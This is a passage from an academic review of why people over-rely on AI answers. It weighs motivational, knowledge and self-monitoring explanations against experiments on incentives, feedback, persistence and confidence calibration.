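Huang and colleagues go further by showing that a perfectly rational worker can over-delegate. In their illustration, a correct result gains the worker 8 points and her employer 14, and a wrong one loses them 6 and 12. The worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose she also loses 2.5 points to the effort of doing the task by hand and none by using the AI, and her employer gives that effort 30% of the weight she does.

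| How the task gets done | Chance of success | Worker's score | Employer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| By AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| By AI, with checks from someone good at finding errors | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker whose most thorough check would find only 23% of the AI's errors does best by handing over the task and not checking, so she gains but her employer loses. A worker whose most thorough check would find 67% of the errors does best by handing over the task and checking, and both she and her employer gain. The first worker reasons correctly. If she stood to gain and lose as much as her employer, the same reasoning would lead her to check too, as the motivational account predicts.

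On the regulation account, however, this calculation requires people to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how much that estimate matters, using a model in which two workers check AI drafts. An error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but takes up ten hours if nobody catches it. The workers care equally about the time involved, but one believes that the AI errs a tenth as often as it does. If the AI's true error rate is above about 8.5%, that worker saves roughly 12 minutes of working time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors.

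The optimistic worker does not lack motivation, but her belief could have two sources, which Lijo's model does not distinguish. She may not know how often the tool errs, which is ignorance. Or she may know its overall error rate and still feel sure of this particular draft because it reads well, which is a failure of monitoring.

Some people, however, see the problem and carry on. Goetze's sister, a hard-working college senior, said that AI was replacing her critical thinking, and found that holding back took a great deal of willpower. She was monitoring her own thinking successfully, so if the regulation account covers her at all, it does so as a failure of control, which is where it is hardest to distinguish from the motivational account.

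### Knowing where the tool fails

Educators increasingly treat AI literacy, which includes knowing how to use and question AI systems, as a competence that students need in its own right, according to *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into two kinds, those that get users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. On the ignorance account, the remedy is to teach people about a system's limits.

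Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) make the best case for blaming ignorance in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. They argue that people are more inclined to scrutinise answers and check sources when they know how models learn, what information they draw on and which tasks are beyond them. Someone who knows that a fluent answer may still be false has a reason to discount the fluency. She can also focus on likely errors, for example by looking up the court cases in a legal draft instead of checking its grammar. If this is right, AI literacy helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones and doesn't just make them suspicious of everything.

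Requarth's experience suggests that knowing the guidelines is not enough to prevent overreliance. Requarth taught scientists to use AI writing tools responsibly for three years, and came to see this as easy compared with the problem of people who understood the guidelines perfectly and still couldn't follow them. One graduate student confessed to using ChatGPT to write her dissertation. She knew it was wrong, but she faced several deadlines and English was not her first language. She had begun with grammar and transitions and gradually handed over more, until she felt unable to write a paragraph without help.

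According to Requarth, a person needs three things to resist a shortcut. She has to know the difference between good and harmful use, be vigilant enough to notice when she is about to move from one to the other, and have enough mental energy left to stop herself. Guidelines supply only the knowledge. Vigilance is difficult because the line between getting help with one's thinking and handing it over is blurred, especially while writing. Energy runs out late at night before a deadline, when even a principled and motivated person may take the shortcut.

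This fits Ben, who knows a suitable check but doesn't think of it when he is busy. But Requarth's evidence comes from teaching, and most of it concerns people who delegated too much, not people who accepted false statements. People can also know the guidelines without knowing where a model fails. A student may know that she should check her references but not that a model can invent one with a plausible title and a real journal's name.

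Defenders of the ignorance account can therefore ask for more specific teaching. The purchasing employee already knew that summaries can be incomplete. If she had also learned that her company's assistant tends to leave out renewal terms, she would have had a good reason to check that clause. But knowledge this specific is close to a monitoring procedure, because it includes when to check and what to look for. The two accounts then support teaching much the same lesson, but differ over whether she would remember it when the summary arrived.

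### Problems with the contrast

Self-regulated learning is the planning, monitoring and adjusting that students do when they study, and most models of it include motivation. A student who regulates her work well has goals she cares about and keeps going when she is bored. If regulation includes motivation, it makes little sense to blame a failure of regulation instead of a failure of motivation. Lau and colleagues include motivation in critical thinking about AI use, and draw on a theory in which people examine information carefully only when they have both the motivation and the ability. Some researchers call one risk of heavy AI use "metacognitive laziness", a phrase that combines both kinds of failure.

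Motivation affects how a person controls her thinking, including how sure she wants to be, whether she acts on a doubt, and whether she learns a procedure. Suppose that four groups each receive 20 wrong answers from an AI. The group with no help catches 4, the group offered a bonus catches 5, the group given a checking rule also catches 5, and the group given both catches 14. In this invented example, most of the gain depends on having both, so neither motivation nor self-regulation alone could explain it.

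Defenders of the regulation account have to concede that motivation is relevant, but they can still argue that accurate monitoring and good procedures make a difference that extra motivation alone cannot.

A person can still be to blame for a failure that has a cognitive cause. *Blaming the intellectually vicious* (Tanesini, 2020) discusses Cassam's distinction between responsibility for acquiring a vice and responsibility for revising it. People form most of their intellectual habits in childhood, so they are seldom responsible for acquiring them. As adults they can often change them, if only indirectly, by practising or by altering their behaviour. Someone unaware of her vice may still be to blame for it if she is at fault for being the kind of person who lacks that awareness.

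Tanesini's example of implicit bias is the closest to overreliance. A person may sincerely believe in racial equality and still associate some groups with violence. Tanesini argues that this bias isn't part of the person's character, since it conflicts with her convictions. The person can still be responsible for it, because she can take steps to remove it or reduce its effects. Similarly, an employee doesn't choose to feel confident when she reads smooth prose, but she may be responsible for what she does about that feeling.

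Ana has never heard of comparing a summary with the original's headings. How much blame she deserves depends partly on how easily she could have learned to do it, so her ignorance is a good excuse in her first week but a poor one after two years of handling contracts.

A harder objection to answer is that the regulation account predicts nothing, because its defenders could describe ignorance, laziness and dishonesty as failures of monitoring or control.

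Lijo discusses an experiment whose results fit several explanations. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that an AI model handled badly. Consultants with the model finished faster than those without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged, correctly, that little depended on their answers in an experiment, and so checked less. Lijo concludes that the published data can't separate these explanations, but that an experiment could by varying the stakes or telling people the model's error rate on the task. Someone who sees overreliance as a failure to regulate one's own thinking would add that the answers may have felt right.

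Lijo ran a version of this test with an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings, with costs held constant. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment shows how to change a belief while holding everything else fixed, though it is not evidence about human users.

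Besides measuring confidence separately, defenders of the regulation account therefore have to name the cue and the check before they see the results. The account could then fail, for example if people who miss errors doubt the wrong answers just as much as people who catch them, or if a specific procedure helps no more than spending the same amount of time encouraging people to be careful.

### Deferring for good reason

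On Fok and Weld's standard, a person who doesn't check an AI's answer may be acting sensibly, although all four accounts assume that something went wrong. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends belief on authority in general. She argues that if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working out the question herself, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons, not just add to them. In Zagzebski's view, the person loses no autonomy by deferring, because good self-government requires it. Even thermometers and GPS systems count as authorities in this sense, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Epistemic Authority*, the book in which Zagzebski developed this view.

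*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the case for deferring to AI systems that reliably outperform us. Someone who mixes her own reasons into such a system's verdicts lowers her accuracy. Someone who never checks her calculator is still regulating her thinking, because she has made a single decision to trust it for thousands of sums.

How reliable the AI has to be depends on the cost of an error. Lijo's model gives the error rate below which checking does not pay:

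q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an existing error, R is the number of minutes it takes to repair it, and c is the number of minutes somebody loses later if it is missed. If a draft contains an error, the first minute of checking has about a one in κ chance of finding it, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking is worth starting only if the chance of an error is greater than q†. With the earlier figures of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If a missed error wastes only an hour, q† is 5/50, or 10%.

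A worker who knows the AI's error rate should check less as the AI improves. With the same figures, she should spend about 12 minutes on each draft when one in ten contains an error, less than a minute when one in a hundred does, and no time once the rate falls below 0.85%. Until the rate falls that low, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, because each improvement in the AI leads her to check less. On these assumptions, some errors will always get past even a worker who checks as much as she should.

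The reasoning is less secure when errors are rare but very serious. If a missed error wastes a hundred hours, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, and someone has to establish that the AI's error rate is below that. Lijo calculates that a person would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. For 0.08%, the same formula gives almost 3,600 drafts.

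Hardly anyone keeps such records, and ordinary experience is a poor substitute. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) introduces the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance they could independently justify. Satisfactory use keeps increasing their reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. An employee who has forwarded two hundred unread summaries knows only that nobody has complained. If she is unsure of the error rate, she should err towards overestimating it, because in Lijo's model underestimating it tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per draft, while overestimating it tenfold loses about 7.

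A calculation about a single draft also leaves out the loss of skill. Lange warns that experts who always defer may lose the ability to challenge an AI when it performs badly. A worker who is out of practice would take longer to find an error, which raises κ in Lijo's formula. If κ rises from 5 minutes to 15, the threshold rises from 0.85% to about 2.5%. She then has reason to skip checks that used to be worthwhile, so she gets even less practice. She could eventually become unable to check at all, even if every decision she made was reasonable.

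Deference also goes wrong when people can't tell which tasks are safe. Suppose an AI makes errors in 0.1% of its drafts on 97 of every 100 tasks, and in 20% on the other three. Its average error rate is about 0.7%, which is below the threshold for checking, so a worker who knows only the average won't check anything. She then loses an average of 360 minutes to errors on the three risky tasks. If she could recognise those tasks and check them for about 16 minutes each, the total would fall to about 70 minutes, including the checks, repairs and the few errors she still missed.

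Lange accordingly rejects complete replacement of one's own reasons. People should defer by default to a system with proven superiority, but hold back or think again in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system probably did not consider.

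Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems met the requirements for this kind of deference. Greater accuracy alone would not be enough, because the requirements also include ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to detect when one of the four situations has arisen.

These conditions work like monitoring procedures, since a person can use them to decide when to stop deferring. Sound deference therefore depends on monitoring, which many users lack according to the regulation account. The purchasing employee could reasonably stop comparing summaries of routine orders with the originals, as long as some cue, such as a contract lasting more than a year, still prompted her to read the full text.

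## Experiments that change what users stand to gain or lose

If people accept wrong answers only because checking isn't worth the effort, they should check more when being right matters more. Several teams have tested this by paying people for accuracy or holding them responsible for their decisions. Higher stakes often reduce overreliance, but much of it remains. Some of the experiments also changed other things along with the stakes.

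Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put the motivational prediction into a formula. A person gains γ from a correct decision and loses β from a wrong one, and working out the answer herself costs her λ in effort. If her own chance of being right is h and the AI's is a, then accepting the AI's answer is worth aγ − (1 − a)β to her, and working it out is worth hγ − (1 − h)β − λ. She does better to accept whenever

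a ≥ h − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose she gains 10 points for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, and would give up 2 points to avoid the effort. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.1. If she would be right 75% of the time on her own, she can accept the answers of an AI that is right only 65% of the time and be no worse off. If the stakes are ten times higher, the term shrinks to 0.01 and the AI has to be right 74% of the time. High enough stakes therefore remove almost all of her reason to over-rely.

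As in Lijo's model, a user may misjudge how often the AI errs. If she believes it is right 90% of the time, she will accept its answers whatever the stakes. Overreliance that persists when the stakes are high would therefore suggest that people misjudge the accuracy of the AI's answers or of their own.

### Earlier studies of rewards and accountability

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit framework with a simulated AI that helped people find the exit of a maze. Adding explanations to the AI's answers made no difference to overreliance when the mazes were easy, but reduced it when the mazes were hard, and reduced it more when the explanations were easy to follow. In a study of 114 people that varied the payment for a correct answer, overreliance fell as the payment rose.

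These results are good evidence that people weigh effort against reward. But anyone can see how to check the answer to a maze by tracing the route, whereas someone reading a clear summary of a contract may not realise that there is anything to check.

Psychologists had studied accountability long before that, mostly with automated aids like those in cockpits. They distinguished errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, following the aid without checking or despite contrary evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as finding that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance and errors of commission.

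An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated scenarios and made some of them accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly improve or worsen it. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, whichever group they were in. This partly supports the ethical account's claim that a weak sense of duty causes overreliance, although the researchers made the comparison after the fact, and the pilots who felt more accountable may have differed in other ways, such as experience.

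### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people and preregistered their hypotheses. Participants solved seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. Most had a chat window where they could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o if they wished. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

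Study 1 was a laboratory experiment with 359 people. Those without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the assistant also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

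Many people who followed a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway, since people without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave do not calculate how much harm the wrong advice did, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles for which it was available, and people asked for it on 52.8% of those. If it affected only the people who asked, they lost a right answer in about 27 of every 100 consultations. That is a large effect, but only about a third of what the 79.8% figure might suggest.

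In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. The deadline lowered accuracy without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with a deadline did not consult the assistant more often (49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without one), and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% and 74.6%). If people simply weighed effort against benefit, those in a hurry should have relied on it more. Typing a question takes time too, which may be why they did not consult it more. The deadline had a clearer effect on successful corrections. In an analysis that pooled all three studies, people under time pressure rejected the assistant's wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 points fewer than people without time pressure.

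Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They define it as a "behavioral and motivational tendency" to defer judgement, effort and responsibility to the AI, so motivation is part of the concept. But they deny that people are merely saving effort. In their view, fluent and confident answers weaken the metacognitive signals that would normally make people stop and think. This explanation is close to the regulation account.

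Their results on personality are mixed in the same way. In the pooled data, an increase of one standard deviation in enjoyment of demanding thought more than halved the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it, as the motivational account predicts. But the same increase in reasoning ability, which is not a matter of motivation, reduced the odds by over 60%. Trust in AI increased the odds more than fourfold.

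One weakness of the experiments is that they recorded people's answers but not how much thought went into them. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender whenever someone adopted the assistant's wrong answer, which gave a rate of 73.2% across the three studies. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle for two minutes, reached the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the assistant give the same answer would count as surrendering.

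Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, accept that cognitive surrender captures something important. But they argue that the theory behind it, in which AI becomes a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation, faces serious problems, and they prefer their own theory, "System 0". *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the concept of cognitive surrender outside the laboratory, to students who spent less time on maths problems and retained less once they had generative AI. The pattern varied with the students' age and with supervision. The paper interprets this as surrender across a whole population, though supervision would also matter if unsupervised students simply took the easier route.

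### Payment and feedback together

Shaw and Nave's Study 3 bears most directly on motivation. They recruited 450 people online and offered about half of them 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery. This group also learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The control group got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | Control group | Payment and feedback |
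|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers rejected, when consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Puzzles solved without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the share of the assistant's wrong answers that people rejected, but people still accepted most of them. Among those who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy was 44 points higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong, compared with 50 points in the control group. Among all participants, this difference fell only slightly, from about 38 points to 35.5.

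The group with payment and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers as the control group, but its accuracy still depended almost as much on whether the assistant was right. This is because people in that group also solved many more puzzles without help and did better when the assistant was right. Compared with working alone, a wrong answer from the assistant lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 points in the group with payment and feedback, which had more correct answers to lose.

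Participants were slightly more confident with the assistant (82.2%) than without it (77.5%). They were about equally confident whether the assistant's answer was right or wrong, although their accuracy differed by 37 points. Still, the answers they felt surer of were more likely to be correct.

Study 3 can't establish that motivation alone caused the improvement, because it combined a bonus with feedback. Both can give people a reason to try harder, but feedback also gives them new information. Someone who felt sure of an answer and then saw that it was wrong has learned that her feeling of certainty is unreliable, which helps her monitor her own thinking. She may also have learned that the assistant is often wrong, which is the kind of knowledge people lack according to the ignorance account. To separate these effects, Shaw and Nave would have needed one group with payment but no feedback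 and another with feedback but no payment.

### Did people become more suspicious or more discerning?

These results can also be analyzed by calculating sensitivity (d'), counting rejected answers as doubted ones. Shaw and Nave do not report d', but they give the percentages needed to calculate it.

| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with the assistant | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
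| Study 3, control group | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

The control group in Study 3 did little better than someone who rejects answers at random, and Shaw and Nave found no statistically reliable difference between how often it rejected wrong answers and how often it rejected right ones. With payment and feedback, d', which measures how well people tell the two apart, was about four times as high.

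Greater suspicion alone could not have produced this result. If people had become more suspicious until they rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, with their sensitivity still at 0.31, they would also have rejected about 31% of the right ones. They rejected only 7.8%, fewer than the control group did. They could not have learned from the feedback which answers to reject, because the assistant was right or wrong at random, so they must have used something in the puzzles or in the assistant's explanations.

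This result fits the regulation account, but effort could also explain it. Shaw and Nave recorded only the final decision, after any checking, whereas d' in the invented example of the 100 AI answers measured doubts that arose before a check. Suppose a participant picks half of the puzzles at random, solves them correctly and accepts the assistant's answer to the rest. She will reject about half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, so her d' will be high even though she couldn't tell which answers needed checking. The paid participants also solved far more puzzles without the assistant, which suggests that at least part of the gain came from working harder on the puzzles.

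To tell whether people became better at judging which answers to doubt or simply worked harder, an experimenter would have to record which answers they doubted before they began to check. The figures are also averages over many people and cover only those who chose to open the chat.

### Payment without feedback

Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for accurate answers without telling them how they were doing. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the AI model in the experiment almost always got wrong, so following its advice could not count as sensible delegation. Participants could always decline to answer.

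Access to the AI made people much less likely to choose this last option. In the first study, they declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In three later studies, each with more than 800 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know".

| Study | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
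|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: AI on request, payment explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: AI on request, reminder with each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: AI shown automatically, reminder with each question | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paid participants asked for the AI's advice less often than unpaid ones, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. But they still did much worse than people without the AI. Payment removed about a third of the loss in accuracy that came with the AI in Studies 3 and 4, and less in Study 2.

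Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity", because people could use their own judgement when they had a reason to. This motivational reading fits the part of the effect that payment removed, but it fits the rest less well. With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. Paid participants with the AI in Study 2 were 73.5% confident on average, so at that confidence they should have answered, and they could expect to gain nearly 5 cents a question. Only 17% of their answers were correct, and they lost about 6 cents a question. They wanted the money and acted sensibly on their confidence, but their confidence was wrong. A larger bonus would not have corrected it unless it also made them re-examine the answer.

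The payments were small, although the maximum of 60 cents was more than the basic fee of 30 pence. Larger sums might have had a larger effect. The payment did not reliably make participants decline more often in Study 2, where they read about it only once, but it did in Study 3, where a reminder appeared with every question. A reminder that a wrong answer costs money also prompts people to ask themselves how sure they are. Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings as well, so it is unclear which change mattered.

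Paying people a bonus for accuracy can also fail to help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that human raters scored 67.3% without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus also did not improve their overall accuracy when they had AI assistance.

### Feedback without payment

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that feedback on its own can have a large effect. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In one experiment, the assistant was either right about the first four or wrong about all four. On the fifth, it always argued against the correct answer that the participant had been surest of. A random half of the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

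| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Gave in on the fifth, with feedback | Gave in on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people showed no clear adjustment to the assistant's record, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, they deferred far less often to an assistant that had misled them. This change happened without extra pay, so feedback could explain much of Shaw and Nave's result.

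But feedback taught people more about the assistant than about its arguments. When the assistant was wrong once after being right four times, two-thirds of those who had seen its record let it talk them out of an answer they had been about 95% sure of. By then they had good reason to trust it. This supports the ignorance account, since people had not known how often this assistant erred. There is little sign that feedback made them better at noticing a particular error.

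Another result makes it harder to apply this finding to Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where the assistant was right about half of the time. In two earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues used an assistant that was right on two of the first four questions. It persuaded participants on the last question 80% of the time with feedback and 88% without. The experiments took place at different times, and participants had been unsure about the last question. Still, feedback seems to help much less when the assistant has a mixed record. Shaw and Nave's participants may have needed the money as well as the feedback, or they may have benefited from being able to check the puzzles themselves.

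### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues paid people extra for correct answers they reached themselves, rather than for correct answers in general. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. A control group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had classified the photograph themselves. A third group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had classified the photograph themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

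| | Control | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted without an attempt | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every photograph cut reliance by three-quarters, and accuracy fell slightly. Some of the independence was also fake, because participants often chose to classify a photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. They did this at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% in the control group. An employer who paid staff for not accepting AI answers might get the same result.

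The targeted bonus worked better, improving accuracy by more than seven points on the photographs that people usually classify better than the AI. However, participants found the task more demanding, got through fewer photographs, and accepted fewer of the AI's answers on photographs that it usually classifies better. Overall, extra effort helped when participants applied it to the right photographs.

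This result does not clearly support the motivational account. A bonus that appears only when the AI is unsure gives people a reason to think, but it also signals when to do so, much like a monitoring procedure. Participants in all three groups could see the AI's confidence, but those in the control group made less use of it. They may not have thought checking was worth the effort, or they may not have connected low confidence with a need to check. Adding a group that saw a plain reminder instead of the bonus would help to decide between these explanations.

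### Giving up sooner after help from AI

Using AI could also contribute to overreliance by making people less willing to exert themselves, an effect that bonuses don't reveal. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution by typing "answer?". They then lost access to the assistant without warning and were given three more problems to do alone. Others worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

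| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

After sessions of about 15 minutes, people who had used the AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in Experiment 2 was not statistically significant. Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weaker participants with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Experiment 2 avoided this by testing everyone beforehand without help, and the differences were smaller.

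How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In Experiment 2, 61% said that they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. The two groups had done equally well on the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping problems as a measure of motivation, because trying them required only effort. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. If so, each use of AI would make the next more tempting and make checking its answers feel like more of a burden.

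Their other suggestion, about metacognition, is that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they are capable of, so they may misjudge their ability and skip problems they could have solved. Lack of practice probably contributed too. In Experiment 1, people who had used the AI got about 71% of the problems they attempted right, compared with about 83% for the others, so giving up was only part of the reason they did worse.

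The assistant in these experiments had the correct solution to every problem, so participants had no wrong answers to catch. Testing whether people who give up sooner also miss more of its errors would require an experiment in which the assistant was sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

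## Experiments that measure whether users monitor themselves

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments were about as confident when the assistant's answer was wrong as when it was right. This suggests poor monitoring, but group averages can't show whether individuals could tell their better answers from their worse ones, or whether they would have judged themselves any better without AI. Other researchers have studied monitoring more directly by asking people to rate their own answers, looking at how people divide work between themselves and an AI, or recording what people do during a task.

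### Judging one's own answers

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test, reported in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) in a panel beside the problems. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had solved. On average, they solved 13.0 and thought they had solved 16.5. GPT-4o alone did slightly better than the participants, averaging 13.65.

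Someone can overestimate her total score and still know which of her answers are likely to be wrong. To measure how well people knew this, Fernandes and colleagues calculated each person's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means her confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it distinguishes them perfectly. The average was 0.62, and 36 of the 246 people did no better than chance.

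On the usual bell-curve assumptions, an AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a d' of about 0.43. In the earlier example of 100 AI answers with 20 errors, a user with this sensitivity who checked the 20 answers she doubted most would catch about 6 errors, compared with 4 if she checked 20 at random. The user in that example whose doubts were more accurate caught 12.

This first study had no control group, so Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in earlier research. They estimated that the tendency to overrate oneself was about twice as strong with ChatGPT. For their second study, they recruited 245 people to use ChatGPT and a control group of 207 to work without it. Participants in both groups also expected a bonus of 50 pence if their estimated score came close to their real one.

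| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The difference between the groups almost disappeared. People working alone overestimated themselves as much as people using AI did, and their confidence predicted their errors just as poorly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people monitor themselves badly while using AI, but little evidence that AI makes their monitoring worse.

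Even if people monitor themselves equally poorly with and without AI, the poor monitoring could do more damage with AI. If people recheck answers when their confidence falls below a certain level, as Ackerman and Thompson's theory suggests, they are less likely to recheck an error they feel 83% sure of than one they feel 73% sure of. Accuracy was 18 percentage points higher with ChatGPT, which justified some of the extra confidence, but people were more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Those with ChatGPT made 6.7 errors on average and believed they had made 2.9, while those without it made 10.3 and believed they had made 6.4.

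Without AI, the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues examined this pattern with a model that separates general optimism from noise, meaning a lack of information about one's own skill. People working alone showed both, while people using ChatGPT showed the optimism but no reliable sign of the extra noise. This suggests that overrating one's AI-assisted work is not specific to people who are bad at the task.

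### Overrating oneself or overrating the AI

People can overestimate their scores without misjudging their own thinking. In the first study, participants also guessed how many problems ChatGPT would solve on its own and how many they would have solved without it. After the test, they guessed an average of 17.7 for ChatGPT, about four too many, and 11.6 for themselves, about two more than the 9.45 that people averaged in the earlier research without AI.

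Someone who believes that ChatGPT gets almost 18 problems right, and who mostly copies its answers, could estimate her own score at about 17 without consulting any feeling of certainty. Her mistake would be about the tool, as the ignorance account holds. But using the tool did not correct this mistake. Before the 20 problems, participants guessed on average that ChatGPT would get 16.5 right, and afterward they rated it slightly higher, although it had gotten about a third wrong. They received no feedback, so they could have noticed its errors only by doubting its answers themselves.

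Knowledge of AI did not help participants judge themselves either. Those who claimed more technical understanding on a 31-item AI literacy questionnaire overestimated their test scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. They did not solve more problems, and in the second study their confidence was a slightly less accurate guide to which of their answers were right. This counts against the ignorance account, but a correlation of 0.2 explains only about 4% of the variation between people. The questionnaire also relied on self-ratings, so a general tendency to rate oneself highly may have inflated both participants' claims of technical knowledge and their estimates of their test scores.

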